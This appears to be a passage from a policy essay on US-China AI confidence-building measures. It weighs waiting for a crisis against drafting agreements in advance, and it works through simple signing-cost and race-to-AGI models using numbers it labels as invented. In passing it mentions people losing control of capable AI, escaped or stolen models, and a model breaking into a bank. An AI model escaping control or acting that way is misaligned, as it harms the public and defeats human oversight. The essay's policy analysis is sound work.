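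Measures agreed before a crisis may also be empty, because governments that are not frightened tend to accept only measures that do not constrain them. The September 2026 channel, which has no defined duties, looks like an example. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly partly because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade. A former American diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes. An empty measure could even do harm if leaders announced it and then considered the problem solved.

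A government that asks for a measure in calm times shows that it wants one, and its rival can demand concessions in return. Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will do this before joining an incident channel, as it has with earlier arrangements. On the Chinese side, Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports a warning from the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. If an incident frightened both governments equally, neither could demand concessions from the other.

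Some critics go further and oppose signing anything. *AI Dialogue with China*, which the American think tank R Street wrote shortly before the May 2026 summit, cites two agreements that hurt the countries that kept them. Japan left the system of naval limits in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around those limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly built a huge programme to make them. AI would be harder to check than the tonnage of battleships. However, both examples are arms control agreements, and R Street considers crisis channels such as the Moscow hotline valuable. Its argument is a good reason to keep limits on AI out of a confidence-building measure, but not to postpone the measure.

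### The case against waiting

Waiting for a crisis assumes that governments will be able to act on its lessons. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that on the present course people will probably lose control of very capable AI systems, and that this would probably lead to human extinction. Even a lower risk would be a problem for a plan to learn from the first serious AI event. If one such event in ten were beyond recovery, to use an invented figure, the plan would have a 10% chance of leaving nobody able to use the lesson. The historical record doesn't reflect this risk, because governments survived every crisis that led to an agreement.

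A recoverable event might not teach a clear lesson either. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI extinction risk, argues that warning shots are unlikely to be clear and that they would help much more if people started preparing now. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the first claim, since experts still disagreed about how alarming it was even after they knew the facts.

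The argument about unknown faults is also weaker than it looks, because people have often identified the fault before the disaster. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* notes that engineers warned about the space shuttle Challenger's seals in cold weather, and that several analyses predicted a tsunami large enough to overwhelm the defences at Fukushima. Hindsight makes such warnings look more obvious than they were, because people forget the ones that came to nothing. Still, experts had recommended prompt notice of nuclear accidents before Chernobyl, and both superpowers had proposed better communications before the missile crisis, but governments lacked the will to act on these ideas.

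#### Rules written in a hurry

Governments that act in a panic may guard only against the kind of disaster that just happened. The convention that followed Chernobyl, for example, obliges states to report reactor accidents but not accidents with nuclear weapons. According to the forum post *Lessons from the Iraq war for AI policy*, an AI catastrophe on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001 could also open the way to extreme policies that are not a direct response to it, and the people who favoured those policies might carry them out badly.

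The export controls that the American government placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a mild example of haste. They came three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, and led Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. By mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander write, the government had lifted the controls on Fable and limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A hasty agreement between two rivals would be much harder to change than a hasty order, which one government can reverse within weeks.

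A crisis can also pass without producing any rules. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but Chatham House finds that the attack led to minimal international governance, because no institution had the authority or a mechanism ready. The COVID-19 pandemic was far worse and also led to little lasting international cooperation, partly because governments disputed where the disease came from and whom to blame. Governments could easily have the same dispute over an AI incident.

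#### A channel needs practice

Officials also need to use a channel before they depend on it. Ruhl gives an example from 2020, when American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the defence telephone link to tell his counterpart that no attack was coming. The two countries had set up the link 12 years earlier. If they had waited for such a scare before setting it up, Milley would have had to find another way to reach his counterpart while the Chinese military was already worried.

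The American and Chinese militaries now practise crisis communication through routine meetings. In November 2026, their officers discussed additional channels (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026) and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2026). Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI dialogue on the same model, because Washington and Beijing have kept such meetings going when they were regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. Regular contact cannot guarantee an answer in an emergency, and Beijing left American calls unanswered after the embassy bombing of 1999 and the Hainan collision of 2001. But without regular contact, officials would have to work out during the emergency whom to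 call and what to say.

### When a state would sign

A simple condition brings these arguments together. A state signs a measure when

p × L × r > c

Here *p* is the chance of the disaster as the state's leaders see it, *L* is the loss if it happens, *r* is the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and *c* is the harm to the state from signing, including revealed secrets, concessions to the rival, and criticism at home for dealing with an enemy. Each state has its own values for these terms, and two rivals will agree to a measure only if the condition holds for both.

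All the numbers in this table are invented. The loss is always 1,000 units, and the cost is in the same units.

| Situation | p | r | Benefit (p × 1,000 × r) | Cost c | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 10% | 1 | 3 | No |
| After a crisis that both sides see as a shared danger | 5% | 10% | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| After a crisis that ends in mutual blame | 5% | 10% | 5 | 8 | No |
| Calm, with a cheaper measure | 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
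| Calm, with a cheap but nearly empty measure | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | No |

A crisis helps mainly by raising *p*. It may also raise *r*, because negotiators who know the fault can design a better remedy. But it can also raise the cost, as the collision off Hainan probably did, because leaders on both sides would have looked weak if they gave way.

Lowering the cost from 3 to 0.5 has the same effect on the decision as the crisis does. Diplomats have lowered it before by taking the hotline and the notice of missile launches out of larger treaties. For AI, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping export controls and China's open-source models off the agenda and ruling out trading favours. Each government would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would make its precautions depend on what the other did. Karson and Koh would make their channel voluntary and put it in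 civilian agencies, which they think are less exposed to political shocks than the armed forces. They suggest the State Department as a possible American host, partly because it already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link with Moscow. Using an existing office saves money and gives critics less to attack.

Negotiators can go too far in making a measure easy to sign. If they remove its content, *r* falls along with *c*, as in the last row. A government might still sign for the sake of a successful summit, which in effect makes *c* negative. China may have accepted the September channel partly for this reason. The condition therefore explains why governments sign empty measures, and a signature alone is poor evidence that a measure removes any risk.

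The condition also shows why waiting for a crisis is odd. In the example, the crisis changes what leaders believe about the danger, but the true chance of disaster may have been 5% all along. Evidence can change those beliefs with less harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Chinese officials may well take such findings more seriously from a Chinese laboratory. The Endowment suggests that the two governments start by discussing how to test models for these risks. This would take little effort and could raise both governments' estimates of *p* if the tests found real dangers.

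### Agreeing cheap measures and drafting the rest

Some useful measures will meet too much resistance to be adopted in calm times. For example, an incident channel works much better if a government can hand over a company's records, but companies and intelligence agencies would resist a standing duty to share them. Governments should agree now on measures that face little opposition, such as contact points, shared definitions and regular exchanges on testing, and draft the more contentious ones for use after a crisis.

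Chatham House calls such drafts "off-the-shelf" agreements. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, under which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments supported it. The institute recommends that governments settle the scope, main duties and wording of an AI draft in advance, divide it into parts usable separately, and rely on existing bodies to enforce it. Governments would also agree on "red lines" that, if crossed, would bring particular parts into use.

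For instance, the part on stolen weights could specify whom the owner's government must warn and which technical details would help other countries recognise a copy. If the first crisis involved a drone instead, governments would set that part aside and use another. This partly answers the worry about not knowing which fault to fix.

Having a draft ready helps governments reach an agreement faster once they are willing, but does little to make them willing. The Kigali Amendment did not follow a sudden disaster, so it shows only that a draft can save time once support arrives. The nuclear guidelines of 1985 are a better precedent, because governments turned much of their content into a binding convention within five months of Chernobyl. But the proposal for nuclear risk centres was also ready before the scares of 1983, and the superpowers still took four more years to sign an agreement.

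Governments can also prepare at home. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that officials should stop trying to rank AI disasters by likelihood, because expert forecasts differ too widely. Instead, it recommends building a library of varied scenarios, rating each government capability against every scenario, and prioritizing the capabilities that help in many of them. The ability to reach a technically competent official in the other capital within an hour would probably score well, since it would help with an escaped model, a stolen one or a false accusation. Mengesha and colleagues have so far tried the method only in a pilot covering four classes of severe threat.

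Chinese guidelines already set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. American negotiators could propose those levels as the starting point for a shared scale.

Preparation also offers some protection against panic. *Preparing for a warning shot* compares it to making a commitment before knowing whom it will favour, since people who decide on a response early are less likely to bend it to their interests later. There is a little evidence that preparation helps in practice. Some readers of *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a planning memo from early 2026, told its author that plans based on it were very useful during the response to the Hugging Face break-in. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and comes from people who liked the memo.

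Other preparations are far more ambitious. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. Drafting the rules for a halt would take few resources, but building the capacity to enforce one would require governments to monitor specialised chips, which is arms control and would take far more resources than an incident channel. A collection of drafts can also become an excuse for delay if officials start using it to postpone every difficult measure.

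### A model in which a warning shot does not slow the race

Tan (2025) disputes the assumption made so far that a frightening event makes governments more careful. His argument, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), concerns the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can.

In the model, two players compete to deploy AGI first. The one that does so is the leader and the other is the follower. The prize is worth *V*, and the follower gets a share *S* of it. The leader pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe. Otherwise there is a global disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

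- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player races as long as leading has a higher expected value than following. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2S)πV − I, because the disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels. The player therefore deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. The follower suffers the disaster as much as the leader does, so holding back does not protect a player from it.

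In an example with invented numbers, the prize is 100, the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 50% and the follower's share is zero. A warning shot then convinces both players that the loss from a disaster would be 1,000 instead of 200.

| What the player believes | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal safety, D = 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| Equal safety, D = 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |
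| Own system 50% safe, rival's 40%, D = 200 | −60 | −120 | 60 |
| Own system 50% safe, rival's 40%, D = 1,000 | −460 | −600 | 140 |
| Both systems only 5% safe, D = 1,000 | −955 | −950 | −5 |

In the first two rows, both players expect to lose by deploying and would be better off if neither did. Each deploys anyway because it expects the other to. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as *D* grows.

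The third and fourth rows show how a warning shot can speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the disaster terms no longer cancel, and the advantage of leading grows by D × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The worse the disaster seems, the more urgent it becomes to get there before the rival. An American official who trusted American laboratories more than Chinese ones could therefore conclude from an accident in China that the United States must hurry to get there first.

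The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 shows that a shock can accelerate a race. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* reports that Congress passed a large education act within a year, and that the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. But Sputnik was a rival's success, and an accident that embarrassed the leading country might have a different effect.

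#### What the result depends on

The model differs from a nuclear standoff in one assumption. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike normally survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. Only attacking brings the losses of war, so a larger *D* deters it. In the model of the AGI race, a player that waits faces a rival that deploys. Tan acknowledges a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable when the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of being first, but he replies that it describes players who have not yet started racing. It is therefore crucial to know whether the United States and China can still choose together not to deploy a dangerous system, which cannot be determined from the algebra.

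The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the example, if the follower received 40% of the prize, the advantage of leading would fall to zero. Tan therefore proposes that players agree to share the gains, or that regulators make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit. The deposit works because it lowers only the leader's payoff. He thinks a warning shot would help if it were severe enough to lead to such rules.

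A warning shot could also slow the race in another way, which follows from his own formula. He treats the event as news about *D*, but an accident may mainly teach people that AI is harder to control than they thought, which lowers π. In the last row of the table, both players now believe that any system has only a 5% chance of being safe. Leading is then slightly worse than following, because the prize is too unlikely to justify the investment. In this example, π has to fall very far before leading becomes the worse option, so this gives only modest grounds for hope.

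### Whether the model applies to confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures do not require a state to slow AI development, so adopting one is a different choice from agreeing to slow down. A state that joins an incident channel, for example, can keep developing AI at the same pace. Just before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about.

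Let *R* be the value of a state's position in the race. The state's expected value is R − pL without the measure and R − p(1 − r)L − c with it. The difference is prL − c, which gives the same signing condition as before. This time *R* cancels out, while *p* and *L* remain. A warning shot that raises *p* or *L* therefore makes a state more willing to sign, even if it does nothing to slow the race. A state that refuses to join a channel between two countries also leaves both without one, whereas a player that holds back from deploying AGI cannot stop its rival from deploying it.

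The cancellation fails if a measure changes *R*, as some proposed measures might. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, because each player could see that the other was years from success. Near the end it could backfire, since a player that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Ruhl suggests giving notice of major training runs, which would reveal something about who was ahead. An incident report would reveal less, although a government that admitted its company's model had broken into a well-defended bank would also show its rival how capable the model is.

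The condition must also hold each time a government needs to use the channel. By then the measure is in place, and the drawback is the embarrassment of reporting a particular accident. A government that expects its rival to stay silent may keep quiet too.

Even a well-used channel would do little about the danger in the race model. It could stop one government from mistaking an escaped model for an attack, but if the disaster is that somebody deploys a system nobody can control, a prompt message to the other government would remove almost none of the risk. In that case *r* is close to zero, and no crisis could make the channel an adequate response.
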